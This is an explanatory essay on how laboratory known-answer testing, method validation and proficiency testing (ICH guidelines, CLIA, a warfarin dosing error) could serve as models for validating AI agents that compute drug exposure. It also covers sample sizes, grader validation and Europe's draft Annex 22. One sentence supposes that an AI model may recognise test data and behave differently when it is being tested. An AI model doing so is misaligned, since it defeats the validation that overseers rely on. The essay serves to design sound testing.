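# Proficiency testing and method validation in regulated laboratories as models for checking AI-run analyses

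## Known-answer testing in laboratories and in AI-run analyses

In a known-answer test, the analyst, human or machine, works on material whose correct result the tester already knows. Laboratories that measure medicines or patients' blood run such tests routinely, mostly because a law or a regulator requires it. For example, a technician adds a weighed amount of a drug to blank plasma, processes it in the same way as the real samples, and compares the measured amount with the amount added. The technician can do this without knowing what might go wrong inside the instrument.

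Organisations now use AI pipelines for some analytical work. An AI pipeline consists of an AI model and the prompts, tools, code and data access it uses to turn raw data into a reported result. Each execution of the pipeline is called a run. A wrong result can look as plausible to its recipient as a right one, a problem that laboratories encountered decades ago.

### Why a plausible result needs an outside check

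Doctors who prescribe warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, set the dose by the International Normalized Ratio (INR). To calculate the INR, a laboratory divides the time the patient's plasma takes to clot by the normal time, then raises the ratio to a power, the International Sensitivity Index (ISI), which varies by reagent. From June 4 to July 25, 2001, a hospital laboratory in Pennsylvania used the wrong ISI for its new reagent. According to CDC's *Adverse Events and Deaths Associated With Laboratory Errors at a Hospital* (2001), the laboratory reported 2,146 tests with correct clotting times but INRs that were too low, and some doctors raised the dose in response.

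Such an error cannot be detected from a low INR alone. In a hypothetical example, not taken from the case, a clotting time twice the normal one gives an INR of 2.0 with an ISI of 1.0, and 2.8 with an ISI of 1.5. Both are ordinary values for a patient on warfarin.

*Lab error kills two patients* reported that the error affected 932 patients, that almost 100 of them received wrong doses, and that the city's health department attributed two deaths to it. Accounts differ on how the error was discovered. That report credits a patient who raised a question, while Teresa Darcy, a laboratory director interviewed for CAP Today's *INR practice gaps found in Q-Probes*, pointed to a coroner who found deaths from unexpected bleeding. In both accounts, the discovery came from outside the laboratory, after staff had released the results and doctors had acted on them for seven weeks.

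The case resembles an AI-run analysis because the laboratory measured clotting times correctly but calculated the INR incorrectly. It also suggests that a known-answer test has to cover the calculation as well as the measurement. A test sample with a known clotting time would have passed on every day of those seven weeks, but one with a known INR, taken through the whole calculation, would probably have failed on the first day.

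Undetected errors were once common in medical laboratories. In 1946 pathologists in Pennsylvania, led by F. William Sunderman, began to check how accurately laboratories made some everyday chemical measurements. Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues (2022) date this first programme to 1947 in *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future*. They report that about 60 laboratories received solutions of nine substances, and that on average 15% of the results were gross errors, around 50% were unsatisfactory and 35% were satisfactory. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) ran a national survey in 1949. Some 500 laboratories, which were already sending results to doctors, took part. Their survey results varied so much that the college's board delayed publication, partly for fear that others would use the figures against pathologists.

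### An invented example: drug exposure from blood concentrations

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company that runs drug trials uses an AI agent, meaning a model that can open files and write and run code without step-by-step instruction. The agent receives the concentrations of a drug in a person's blood at successive times after a dose and returns two numbers. One is the area under the curve of concentration against time (AUC), which measures total exposure to the drug. The other is the half-life, the time the concentration takes to fall by half. The agent handles 1,000 datasets a month.

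Suppose a person receives 100 mg of the drug into a vein. The body clears the drug from 5 litres of blood an hour (the clearance, CL), and the drug spreads through an apparent volume (V) of 50 litres. In the simplest model, which treats the body as one well-mixed container, the concentration starts at 100/50 = 2 mg/L and then falls exponentially:

C(t) = (dose/V) × e^(−(CL/V) × t) = 2 × e^(−0.1t)

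AUC = dose/CL = 100/5 = 20 mg·h/L

half-life = ln 2 × V/CL = 0.693 × 10 = 6.9 h

A tester can therefore choose a dose, a clearance and a volume, and compute concentrations of 2.00, 1.81, 1.64, 1.34, 0.90 and 0.60 mg/L at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 hours. The tester gives the agent the dose, the times and the concentrations, and already knows the correct clearance and volume.

If the agent adds up the area only to the last sample, at 12 hours, and leaves out the tail of the curve, it reports an AUC of about 14 instead of 20. The half-life is still right, and the accompanying explanation may read well. With a real dataset, nobody knows the true clearance, so a reviewer who sees only the AUC and half-life has no grounds for objecting to 14.

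The reviewer could redo the calculation, since analysing data does not use them up as testing uses up a blood sample, but redoing all 1,000 datasets would take the labour that the agent was meant to save. Conventional software computes an AUC reliably from a clean file. Most of the agent's work in the example is preparing that file and making the choices around the calculation. The agent has to determine which column holds the times, what units the laboratory used, what to do with a concentration too low to measure, and which late points define the slope. A mistake in any of these can leave a final number that looks normal.

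### Accuracy, precision and the terms of grading

The standard definitions of accuracy and precision come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common guidelines. ICH's guideline Q2(R2), *Validation of Analytical Procedures* (2023), defines accuracy as how close a result is to the accepted true value, and precision as how close repeated results are to one another.

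If the agent analyses the dataset above three times and returns 17.9, 18.0 and 18.1, it is precise but inaccurate, because the results barely scatter but their mean is 90% of the true value of 20. If it returns 18, 20 and 22, the mean is correct, but a single run can be off by 10%. The usual measure of scatter is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which is 0.6% for the first set and 10% for the second. Repeating the analysis is enough to show the scatter, but detecting the error in the first set requires knowing the true value.

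Precision depends on what the tester holds constant. Repeatability is the spread of results under identical conditions, while intermediate precision is the spread under ordinary changes, such as a different day, analyst or instrument.

The analyte is the substance or property that the laboratory measures. A grader compares each result with the target value, and the acceptance limit is the largest distance from that value that still passes. With a target value of 20 and an acceptance limit of 15%, anything from 17 to 23 passes, so the agent that left out the tail fails, but the one that always returns about 18 passes. The target value can differ from the true value. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Laboratory Requirements*, the US rules for clinical laboratories, it may come from a reference method or be the average of what the participating laboratories reported, after removal of outliers.

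A test sample has good commutability if it behaves in the method as a real sample would. Six points on a perfect exponential curve, with no gaps or measurement noise, would have poor commutability.

### Three uses of known answers, and the rules behind them

Before using a method routinely, a laboratory does a planned study, called method validation, to show that the method is fit for its stated purpose. Analysts then add quality control (QC) samples, whose content they know, to each batch of samples that they process and accept or reject together. From time to time, an outside organiser sends the same unknown samples to many laboratories and grades their answers. Americans call this proficiency testing (PT), while people elsewhere usually call it external quality assessment.

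Validation, QC samples and external proficiency rounds each cover a gap in the others. Validation in the spring could not have caught the reagent change that the Pennsylvania laboratory made in June. QC samples can catch such a change within a day, but a laboratory that works out its own target values may build its own mistake into them. External rounds use target values set by someone else, but they are infrequent. Laboratories that measure drugs in blood also use incurred sample reanalysis (ISR), in which they measure a share of the real study samples a second time. Nobody knows the true values for those samples, so ISR tests only whether the first results can be reproduced.

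Q2(R2) covers the validation of tests that a manufacturer runs on a medicine before releasing it and while it is in storage. ICH approved the original guideline in two parts, in 1994 and 1996, merged them in 2005, and adopted a complete revision in November 2023 to cover newer techniques. ICH does not carry out inspections. National and regional agencies apply the guideline when a company submits its validation data with an application to sell a medicine. The revision took effect in the European Union on June 14, 2024, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH Q2(R2) Validation of analytical procedures*.

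The counterpart for concentrations of a drug in blood and other biological samples is ICH's *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), or M10. It covers samples from clinical trials and some animal studies, and it sets out validation, the QC samples in each batch, and ISR. Booth, Vazvaei and colleagues (2019), in *AAPS Workshop Report on ICH M10*, trace its origin to a series of American workshops that contributed to guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2001. Authorities in Brazil, Europe, Japan and China issued their own rules, and the differences made extra work for companies that applied in several regions, so ICH began work on the subject in 2016. The same agencies enforce M10 when they review applications. M10 covers work only up to the measured concentration, so it does not cover the fictional agent's whole job, which is to calculate AUC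 from concentrations.

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) regulate nearly every US facility that tests human samples for diagnosis, prevention or treatment. Forensic work is exempt, as is research that reports no results on individual patients. A 1967 act had already led to federal proficiency testing of some laboratories, and a National Bureau of Standards study examined the results from 1969 to 1971. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal described laboratories that missed abnormalities in Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer. Moriarty, Fatheree and Laucirica (2009), in *Cytology PT*, regard the 1988 law as the government's response to that article. Congress extended regulation from hospitals and independent laboratories to all testing sites. The detailed rules followed in 1992 and were phased in through 1994 (CDC, *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments*).

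The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal health agency, enforces CLIA. Simple tests with little room for error are exempt from almost all of the rules. Laboratories that do anything more complex must have quality control procedures, take part successfully in an approved PT programme and be inspected at least every two years (CMS, 2006). Among these regimes, only CLIA requires external PT rounds. ICH notes that regulators usually do not require a comparison between laboratories for Q2(R2).

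None of these rules was written with AI agents in mind. Q2(R2) comes closest, with a short passage on results that a statistical model computes from many inputs. The laboratory must validate such a model on samples that were not used to build it.

### Where an AI pipeline differs from an instrument

Known-answer tests check similar systems in laboratories and in AI-run analyses. Under the US rules, a "test system" includes the instructions, instruments, reagents and supplies that produce a result, much as an AI pipeline includes prompts, tools and a model. The Pennsylvania error arose from a mismatch between two parts of the test system that were each fine on their own.

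An AI agent's tasks vary far more than those of a validated laboratory method, which measures a given drug in a given kind of sample using written steps. The agent may get data from a single injection in one dataset and from a week of tablets in the next, with two samples missing. Success on the first is weak evidence that the agent will succeed on the second, so the tester has to decide what range of tasks a pass should cover.

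Free-text output also complicates testing. An instrument returns a number, but the agent may return a number with a caveat, two numbers and a recommendation, or a correct AUC with a false account of how the AUC was calculated. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as the reported result.

A company that rents its AI model may not know when the supplier alters it, whereas a laboratory usually knows when it opens a new lot of reagent, even if, as in Pennsylvania, it then fails to check it. The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), a professional society, says in its policy report *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* that hospitals may have little information about modifications to the AI systems they use. Performance can also decline if the model stays the same but patients or laboratory methods change. ADLM recommends continuous monitoring and external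 programmes for AI based on proficiency testing. This recommendation rests on an analogy with laboratories and comes from the profession that would supply much of the expertise. The warfarin case suggests that the analogy is fair, at least for unannounced changes.

Finally, an AI model may detect from a file name or overly clean data that it is being tested, and may then behave differently, whereas a mass spectrometer gives the same reading whether a tube comes from a patient or an examiner. Laboratory staff can also recognise test samples, and some have even sent one to another laboratory for analysis. US regulations have a defined term for laboratories that do this a second time.

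## Validating an analysis before it is used

A laboratory that wants to use a new method first writes down what the method is for. ICH expects a written protocol before the validation study begins, as set out in Q2(R2), its guideline for tests on medicines. The protocol names the method's purpose, the characteristics the laboratory will test (such as accuracy), and the criterion for each. After the study, the laboratory summarises the results in a validation report.

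A companion guideline, Q14, covers the development work that comes before the protocol. It took effect in the European Union on the same day as Q2(R2), according to EMA's *ICH Q14 Guideline on analytical procedure development* (2023). During development, analysts learn which conditions disturb the method and how well it has to perform. They set the criteria before the study so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

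### The purpose and the target value

For the invented agent, "computes drug exposure" is too vague a purpose to test. A usable protocol might specify that the agent calculates AUC and half-life for one drug, in adults, after a single intravenous or oral dose, from files supplied by two named laboratories. It might require an AUC within 2% of the target value. A calculation adds no chemical noise, so a larger gap usually means that the agent made a mistake. The protocol also has to set the number of runs behind each reported result. ICH wants a validation study to reflect the number of replicates in routine use, so a company that plans to report the median of three runs should validate the agent the same way.

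The FDA also starts from the model's purpose in its draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. The agency asks companies to define the question the model helps to answer and the model's role in answering it. The amount of evidence they need depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.

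The tester must also decide what the agent's AUC should equal. The true AUC in the example is 20 mg·h/L, because the tester chose the dose and the clearance. But the agent sees only a handful of samples, and a trial's analysis plan usually prescribes a rule for getting from samples to an area. The linear trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and then adds an estimate for the tail:

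area between two samples = (C₁ + C₂)/2 × (t₂ − t₁)

area after the last sample = last concentration / k

In the example, k is the rate at which the concentration falls, 0.1 per hour. For samples at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 hours, the rule gives 14.1 up to the last sample and 6.0 after it, for a total of 20.1. This is slightly high because a straight line between two points on a falling exponential lies above the curve. With samples at only 0, 4, 12 and 24 hours, the lines are longer and the total rises to 21.0.

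A common alternative, the logarithmic trapezoid rule, returns exactly 20.0 for both sets of samples. Suppose the plan prescribes the linear rule, but the agent uses the logarithmic one on the file with four samples. If the tester grades against the true AUC, this agent gets a perfect score even though it departed from the plan, while an agent that followed the plan fails because its result is 5% too high.

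Measurement error widens the gap. If the laboratory reads the 12-hour sample 10% too high, at 0.66 instead of 0.60, the concentration appears to fall more slowly over the last three points, and the linear rule gives 21.7. No analyst could recover the true AUC of 20 from that file. The tester should therefore validate the agent against the value that the prescribed rule gives on the data the agent receives, which conventional software can calculate from a clean copy of the file. Comparing that value with the true AUC is still useful, but it tests the sampling times and the rule, which the trial's designers chose.

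### Choosing the tests

ICH matches the validation tests to a method's purpose. An identity test checks whether a sample contains the right substance. An impurity test either measures the amount of an impurity or checks only that it is below a limit. An assay measures the content or potency of the product.

| Characteristic | Identity | Impurity, measured | Impurity, limit only | Assay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
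| Specificity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Response across the range | no | yes | no | yes |
| Lower limit of the range | no | quantitation limit | detection limit | no |
| Accuracy | no | yes | no | yes |
| Repeatability | no | yes | no | yes |
| Intermediate precision | no | yes | no | yes |

Calculating an AUC resembles an assay, so the agent needs everything in the last column. The agent also makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a dataset has enough late samples to support a half-life estimate. These decisions resemble an identity test, and the tester grades them by counting the wrong ones.

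A laboratory can omit some tests if the technology guarantees the result. In quantitative nuclear magnetic resonance, for instance, the signal is usually proportional to the number of molecules, so ICH's worked example leaves out the range tests. A company could make a similar argument for an agent that must pass the cleaned data to a validated program for the arithmetic, but not for one that writes new code for every dataset. In the first case, the study could concentrate on the agent's choices.

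### Specificity and range

Specificity is the extent to which a method measures the intended analyte without interference from anything else in the sample. ICH sets no minimum number of samples for demonstrating it. For an identity test, the laboratory shows that the test gives a positive result when the substance is present, and a negative result both when it is absent and when the sample contains a closely related compound. For an assay, the laboratory can add impurities to the product and show that the result does not change. It can also compare the result with that of an orthogonal procedure, a second method that ideally works on a different principle.

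In a data file, interference comes from numbers that could be mistaken for the right ones. The tester can add a column of concentrations for a metabolite (a substance the body makes from the drug) or put the planned sampling times next to the actual ones. Neither change should affect the agent's AUC. The file of a person who received a placebo corresponds to a sample without the analyte, and the agent should report that there is no AUC.

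The range of a method is the interval between the lowest and highest results over which it performs acceptably. For an assay, ICH's usual range is 80% to 120% of the declared content. To check that the response is linear, the laboratory measures at least five concentrations spread over the range and fits a straight line to the results. It reports the line's slope, intercept and correlation coefficient, and checks whether the points deviate from the line in a pattern.

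This has no close counterpart for the agent, because the arithmetic is the same for an AUC of 20 as for one of 2,000. What matters more is the shape of the dataset. If sampling stops at time T, the share of the true area that lies in the tail is

share in the tail = 2^(−T/half-life)

When sampling stops at 12 hours, the tail makes up 1.6% of the area for a drug with a half-life of 2 hours, 30% for the drug in the example and 50% for a drug with a half-life of 12 hours. An agent that leaves out the tail could pass a test on short-lived drugs and then report half the true exposure for a long-lived one. The tester therefore has to vary the ratio of sampling time to half-life, as well as the route of the dose, the number of missing samples and the file layout.

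One case from industry suggests how much a validation can miss when its samples don't cover the full range of use. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool proposed risk levels for manufacturing incidents. Each proposal looked reasonable, and quality staff approved them all. A review of several months of results then showed that the tool had never rated an incident at one site as high-risk. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so the tool did not find the words it associated with danger. This is a consultant's account of an unnamed client, and it gives no error rate. Still, a validation with samples from every site would have had a good chance of finding the failure.

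### Accuracy

A laboratory can establish accuracy with a reference material of known purity, with a spiking study, in which it adds a known amount of the analyte to the other components of the sample, or by comparison with an orthogonal procedure. ICH suggests, as an example, three concentrations with three replicates each, every replicate going through the full procedure. The laboratory reports the difference from the true value or the mean recovery:

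recovery = 100% × mean measured value / known value

The recovery is reported with a confidence interval. For the earlier results of 17.9, 18.0 and 18.1 against a target of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 91%. The interval is entirely below the permitted range of 98% to 102%, so three runs are enough to fail the agent on that dataset.

All three approaches carry over to data analysis. A simulated dataset serves as the reference material, and a conventional program run by a specialist serves as the orthogonal procedure. To imitate spiking, the tester can double every concentration in a real dataset. The tester doesn't need to know the true AUC, because the agent's AUC should double and its half-life should stay the same. This test would miss the agent that leaves out the tail, because its AUC would still double, from 14 to 28, but it would catch one that misreads units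 in part of a file.

In certain cases ICH lets a laboratory infer accuracy from good precision, response and specificity. That inference would be unsafe for the agent. If the agent always omits the tail, its results barely scatter, rise in proportion to the dose and are unaffected by irrelevant columns, but in the example they are 30% too low.

### Repeatability and intermediate precision

For repeatability, ICH asks for at least nine determinations across the range, such as three concentrations with three replicates each, or at least six at the normal test concentration. The laboratory reports the standard deviation, the coefficient of variation and a confidence interval. Six results give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the measurements are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 0.6 to 2.5 times the observed one.

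The tester measures the agent's repeatability by giving it the same file in several fresh sessions. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the agent may write different code each time. Conventional code that makes the same analytical choices returns the same number, so most of the scatter comes from differences in those choices. In the file with the misread 12-hour sample, an agent that estimates the slope from the last three points gets an AUC of 21.7, and one that uses the last two gets 22.9. If the plan does not prescribe which points to use, both choices are defensible, and the agent may switch between them from one session to the next.

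Large studies of repeatability exist for older models. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert, in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, sent 726,000 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They asked for the reference interval, the span of results a laboratory regards as normal, for many blood and urine tests in a hypothetical 30-year-old man or woman. They repeated every question 100 times per session, with two sessions a day for five days. The median coefficient of variation was 26.5% for the lower end of the interval and 15.8% for the upper end. At the upper end, GPT-3.5 Turbo's median was nearly four times GPT-4o's.

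These figures probably understate the inconsistency. Meyer and colleagues could analyse only 246,842 intervals, about a third of the answers. They dropped 75 tests because the models did not express the results in consistent units, and 8% of all answers did not follow the requested format. However, the models answered from memory, without a data file or any software, and variation was greatest for poorly standardised tests, where laboratories also disagree on the normal range. The figures are therefore not a sound basis for predicting how much results would vary with a current agent that runs code on real data. The study is more useful for its design, and as a reminder to count answers in the wrong format or unit as failures instead of removing them.

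ICH does not require laboratories to study each change of day, analyst or equipment separately when they test intermediate precision. It sets no general minimum, but its example for quantitative PCR, a method that measures DNA, uses at least three replicates at each level in at least six batches over two or more days. For the agent, the ordinary changes include another user's wording of the request, a software library update and a new model version.

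A nested design can separate the two kinds of precision. The tester runs three versions of the AI pipeline on the same dataset, three times each. In the invented results below, each AUC is a percentage of the target value.

| Pipeline version | Three runs | Mean | Variance within the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99, 100, 101 | 100 | 1 |
| B | 103, 104, 105 | 104 | 1 |
| C | 95, 96, 97 | 96 | 1 |

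The average variance within a version is 1, so the repeatability standard deviation is 1%. The variance of the three means is 16, but a small part of that comes from the scatter of the runs, which the tester subtracts:

variance between versions = 16 − 1/3 = 15.7

intermediate precision = √(1 + 15.7) = 4.1%

A user who stayed with version B would see a spread of 1% and no sign that the results were 4% too high. A full study would repeat this layout on, say, 20 datasets, for a total of 180 runs, and average the variances. It should also report each dataset separately, since a new version may agree with the old one on 19 datasets and give a badly wrong result on the twentieth.

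The comparison with a laboratory weakens when the model changes. A third trained analyst will probably perform much like the first two, because all three follow the same written steps. Results from three versions of a model are weak evidence of how a fourth will perform, since the supplier may have retrained it. It is safer to revalidate after a known model update, and to measure intermediate precision only across changes that the company expects to happen without notice.

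### Detection limits, quantitation limits and robustness

The detection limit is the smallest amount of an analyte that a method can detect, and the quantitation limit is the smallest amount that it can measure with suitable accuracy and precision. ICH gives formulas for both:

detection limit = 3.3σ/S

quantitation limit = 10σ/S

Here σ is the standard deviation of the instrument's response, for example in blank samples, and S is the slope of the calibration curve (the increase in response per unit of concentration). Suppose the response to blanks has a standard deviation of 2 units, and 1 mg/L of the drug adds 200 units. The detection limit is then 0.033 mg/L and the quantitation limit 0.10 mg/L. At the quantitation limit, the signal is ten times its standard deviation, so a single result scatters by about 10%. Alternatively, the laboratory can use a signal-to-noise ratio of 3:1 for detection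 and at least 10:1 for quantitation. It should then confirm the estimated quantitation limit by testing samples near that concentration.

The agent has no σ or S of its own, so it uses the laboratory's detection and quantitation limits. In the example, the concentration 36 hours after the dose is 0.055 mg/L, which the instrument can detect but not measure reliably. The file would probably list it as "below limit", and the agent has to follow the plan's rule for such entries instead of inventing a number or accidentally treating the text as zero.

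ICH also accepts a simpler approach, in which the laboratory analyzes samples of known concentration to find the lowest level it can reliably detect. A tester can do the same with an agent by planting errors of decreasing size in a dataset, such as one concentration that is wrong by a factor of 10, then 3, then 1.5, and finding the smallest error the agent reliably reports. This would be a detection limit for bad data, though no formula links it to the calculation of AUC.

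Robustness is a method's ability to meet its criteria when conditions vary. Analysts usually test it during development by deliberately changing settings, such as the temperature or flow rate in liquid chromatography. To test the agent's robustness, the tester can rename columns, shuffle rows, replace decimal points with commas, give times in minutes or reword the request. None of these changes should alter the AUC. These tests take little work because a script can make hundreds of variants of one file, whereas a chemist has to prepare and run each new condition.

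### Methods that depend on a statistical model

Q2(R2) discusses statistical models under what ICH calls multivariate procedures. For example, a laboratory may shine infrared light through a tablet and use a statistical model to estimate the drug content from the absorption at many wavelengths. Analysts build the model on a calibration set and tune it on test data. They then validate it on independent samples, which ICH defines as samples outside the calibration set. A reference method supplies the target values and should perform at least as well as the laboratory expects the new procedure to.

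The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error of prediction (RMSEP):

RMSEP = √(sum of (predicted value − reference value)² / number of samples)

ICH regards a model as sufficiently accurate if its root mean square error of prediction (RMSEP) on independent samples is close to an acceptable error on the calibration samples. For a model that sorts samples into categories, the laboratory can report the misclassification rate.

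The separation of data applies to the agent too, so any dataset that a developer looks at while improving the prompt becomes part of the calibration set and can no longer be used for validation. But ICH's definition of independence is weak for an AI pipeline, because it allows validation samples to come from the same batch as the calibration samples. By that standard, a tester could tune the agent on 50 simulated files and validate it on 50 more from the same simulator, all with the same column names. The model's supplier may also have trained it on public datasets that the tester plans to use.

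RMSEP suits a method whose errors are mostly small and vary smoothly. Suppose the agent gets 99 of 100 AUCs exactly right and reports 14 instead of 20 for the last. The RMSEP is √(36/100) = 0.6, or 3% of the target, which would look respectable for a chemical measurement even though one person's exposure is 30% too low. The tester learns more about errors of this kind by counting them.

### How many runs a validation needs

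A run passes if every part of the reported result is within its limit, and otherwise it counts as an error. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all free of errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, the company needs enough runs to make that chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the agent has to complete 59 runs without an error. For p = 1%, the agent has to complete 299. At 1,000 datasets a month, a 5% error rate would mean 50 wrong results, and a 1% rate would mean 10.

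| Error rate to rule out | Runs needed with no errors | Runs needed if the plan allows one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The company has to choose between the last two columns before it starts. If it plans 59 runs, sees one error and then continues to 93, an agent with a 5% error rate has a 7.5% chance of passing, not 5%. A strict plan also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 1% completes 59 runs without an error only 55% of the time.

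Nine determinations are enough to establish repeatability in a laboratory, but by this measure nine is very few, because nine error-free runs rule out only error rates above 28%. Nine are enough for laboratories because the scatter of nine chemical measurements gives some indication of how far the next one may stray. The agent's errors are abrupt rather than gradual, so nine correct AUCs give no indication of whether it will leave out the tail in the tenth.

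The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the datasets are a random sample of the agent's real work. Repeats on one dataset break the first assumption. If the agent handles a dose into a vein correctly, it will probably do so all 59 times, and the tester still knows nothing about tablets. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between runs on the same dataset, which is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With m runs on each dataset, the effective number of runs is approximately

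effective number = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose the tester runs each of 12 datasets five times. If the correlation ρ between runs on the same dataset is 0.5, the 60 runs are equivalent to 20 independent runs and can rule out only error rates above 14%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 12, and the bound rises to 22%. Repeats are still useful for measuring repeatability, but to estimate the error rate the tester should use a new dataset for each run. Changing only the numbers does not make a dataset new, because 59 simulated files with the same layout test that layout thoroughly but no others.

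The company also needs a separate sample for each kind of dataset it wants to make a claim about. To show an error rate below 5% separately for injections, tablets, files with missing samples and files from each of the two laboratories, it needs 59 error-free runs in each of the five groups. One dataset can count towards several groups, which reduces the total somewhat.

### Validating an AI grader

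A short script can compare an AUC with its target value, but it cannot judge whether the agent's written explanation matches the calculation. People can, but paying them costs money, so many developers use a second AI model instead. That model is then also a measuring method, and its errors affect the validation result. Suppose 2% of the explanations are wrong, and the grader misses a tenth of those and rejects 5% of the correct ones. The measured error rate would be 6.7%, and most of the rejected explanations would be correct.

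To validate the grader, the tester needs explanations that experts have already marked. The simplest measure, the percentage of agreement, can mislead when most explanations are correct. If experts accept 90 of 100 explanations, a grader that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

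In this case observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.9, so κ is 0, and the grader has shown no ability to tell right from wrong. This form of kappa is designed for exactly two fixed raters. Panels with changing members need other statistics, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles missing ratings.

Researchers often omit this step. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. He also judged that about 80% used a statistic that was missing, incomplete or unsuited to the design. The first finding is firmer, because three language models that coded the same papers largely agreed with him on which ones lacked a statistic. On the broader judgement, the four raters' figures ranged from 61% to 84%. Caban chose the papers by topic and prominence, so the percentages do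 not describe the field as a whole. He proposes an alpha of at least 0.80 when scores decide whether a system goes into use, but he derives this threshold from measurement theory in psychology, not from experience with deployed agents.

For the agent, the more important figure is the share of wrong explanations that the grader misses. By the same sample-size formula, the grader has to catch 59 out of 59 wrong explanations to show a miss rate below 5%. Since a good agent produces few wrong explanations, the tester will have to write most of them deliberately, for example by attaching an account of the logarithmic rule to a result from the linear one. The company can also reduce the grader's work by having the agent report the rule, the points behind the slope and the size of the tail in separate fields, so that a script can check all three.

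### Recording how the agent reached its result

A laboratory keeps the instrument readings behind a result, and validating an AI agent requires a similar record of the files it opened, the code it ran and the choices it made. Without that record, a tester cannot tell a correct calculation from one in which two mistakes cancelled out. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, November 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, makes this record part of what a company validates. It first defines the agent's purpose and risk, then sets basic controls such as limits on data access, tests the agent's behaviour step by step, and specifies the documents to keep. It requires more evidence the more autonomous the agent is, the harder its actions are to reverse and the more it could harm patients.

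Burugupalli and colleagues based the framework on 113 publications and interviews with 18 experts. In one of their examples, an agent ranks hospitals for a clinical trial. It may read the trial's requirements correctly and retrieve the right enrolment history, yet produce a misleading ranking because one step failed to pass on the hospitals' current capacity. Testing each component separately would miss this, just as separate checks of the clotting times and the reagent would have missed the error in the Pennsylvania laboratory.

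The authors applied VITAL to four tasks: analysing how common a disease is and how doctors treat it, choosing trial sites, speeding up slow enrolment and weighing trial designs. Unlike the calculation of AUC, none of these has a single prescribed answer. The authors leave open whether VITAL is itself reproducible, that is, whether different assessors or organisations would reach the same conclusions with it. Most of them work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or the clinical trials company IQVIA, so they know the practical problems and also have an interest in wider use of agents.

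### Europe's draft rules for AI in medicine manufacturing

European regulators have drafted rules that would require many of these steps. The draft, Annex 22, would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines. According to the European Commission, EMA's group of inspectors drafted it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which national inspectorates coordinate their standards. The annex would not apply to the invented agent, because that agent works on clinical trials, but few regulatory texts describe in such detail how to validate an AI model.

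Under PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, a specialist in the process describes the intended use, including rare variations in the input, and approves the pass marks before testing. The test data must cover all of those variations and include enough cases from each subgroup. Developers must never have had access to the test data, and the company must log each use of them. If the company is too small to keep developers separate from staff with access to the test data, anyone who may have seen the data can work on the model only together with a colleague who has not. The draft discourages using generative AI to produce test data or their labels. Simulating concentrations from a formula, as in the running example, would not conflict with this, but the company would still have to show that the simulated files represent real ones.

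The pass marks must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, but few companies know how often their own staff make mistakes. If specialists made 4 errors in 200 past datasets, their error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 5%. The company would need 149 error-free runs to show that the model's error rate is below 2%, and about 600 to show that it is below 0.5%, the lower end of the interval.

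The most disputed passage concerns critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, the draft permits only models that no longer learn and that always return the same output for the same input, and it states that companies should not use large language models. Companies may use large language models in less critical work if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

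This is a stricter standard than Q2(R2) sets for instruments. No chemical method returns exactly the same number twice, so ICH's approach is to measure the scatter and set a limit on it. The draft has some reason to be stricter, because an instrument's scatter is usually small and regular, while a language model can give the right answer 50 times and a plausible wrong one the next. But identical output doesn't prove accuracy, since an agent that omits the tail every time would be consistently wrong. A limit on the measured error rate would address the danger more directly than a ban on variation, if companies can afford enough test runs to make the limit meaningful.

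Industry made a similar case. Pharmaceutical Online reported that the consultation closed in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineering, objected in its *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence* that the draft seemed to sort AI uses into two classes instead of grading them by risk. At a February meeting, companies asked for permission to use language models even in critical work, under a robust framework for managing the risks (EMA, 2026). Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of inspectors, acknowledged in an interview with Cell & Gene (2026) that the comments favoured an approach based on risk and use rather than the type of technology.

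EMA then reopened the question by scheduling a workshop for June 30 and July 1, 2026. Its *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for the invited experts, including how to validate models whose output varies, what evidence would justify relying on guardrails, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards. In February EMA expected a final text of Annex 22 by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) from a meeting on June 16 give early 2027 as the planned date. The annex was still a draft in early November.

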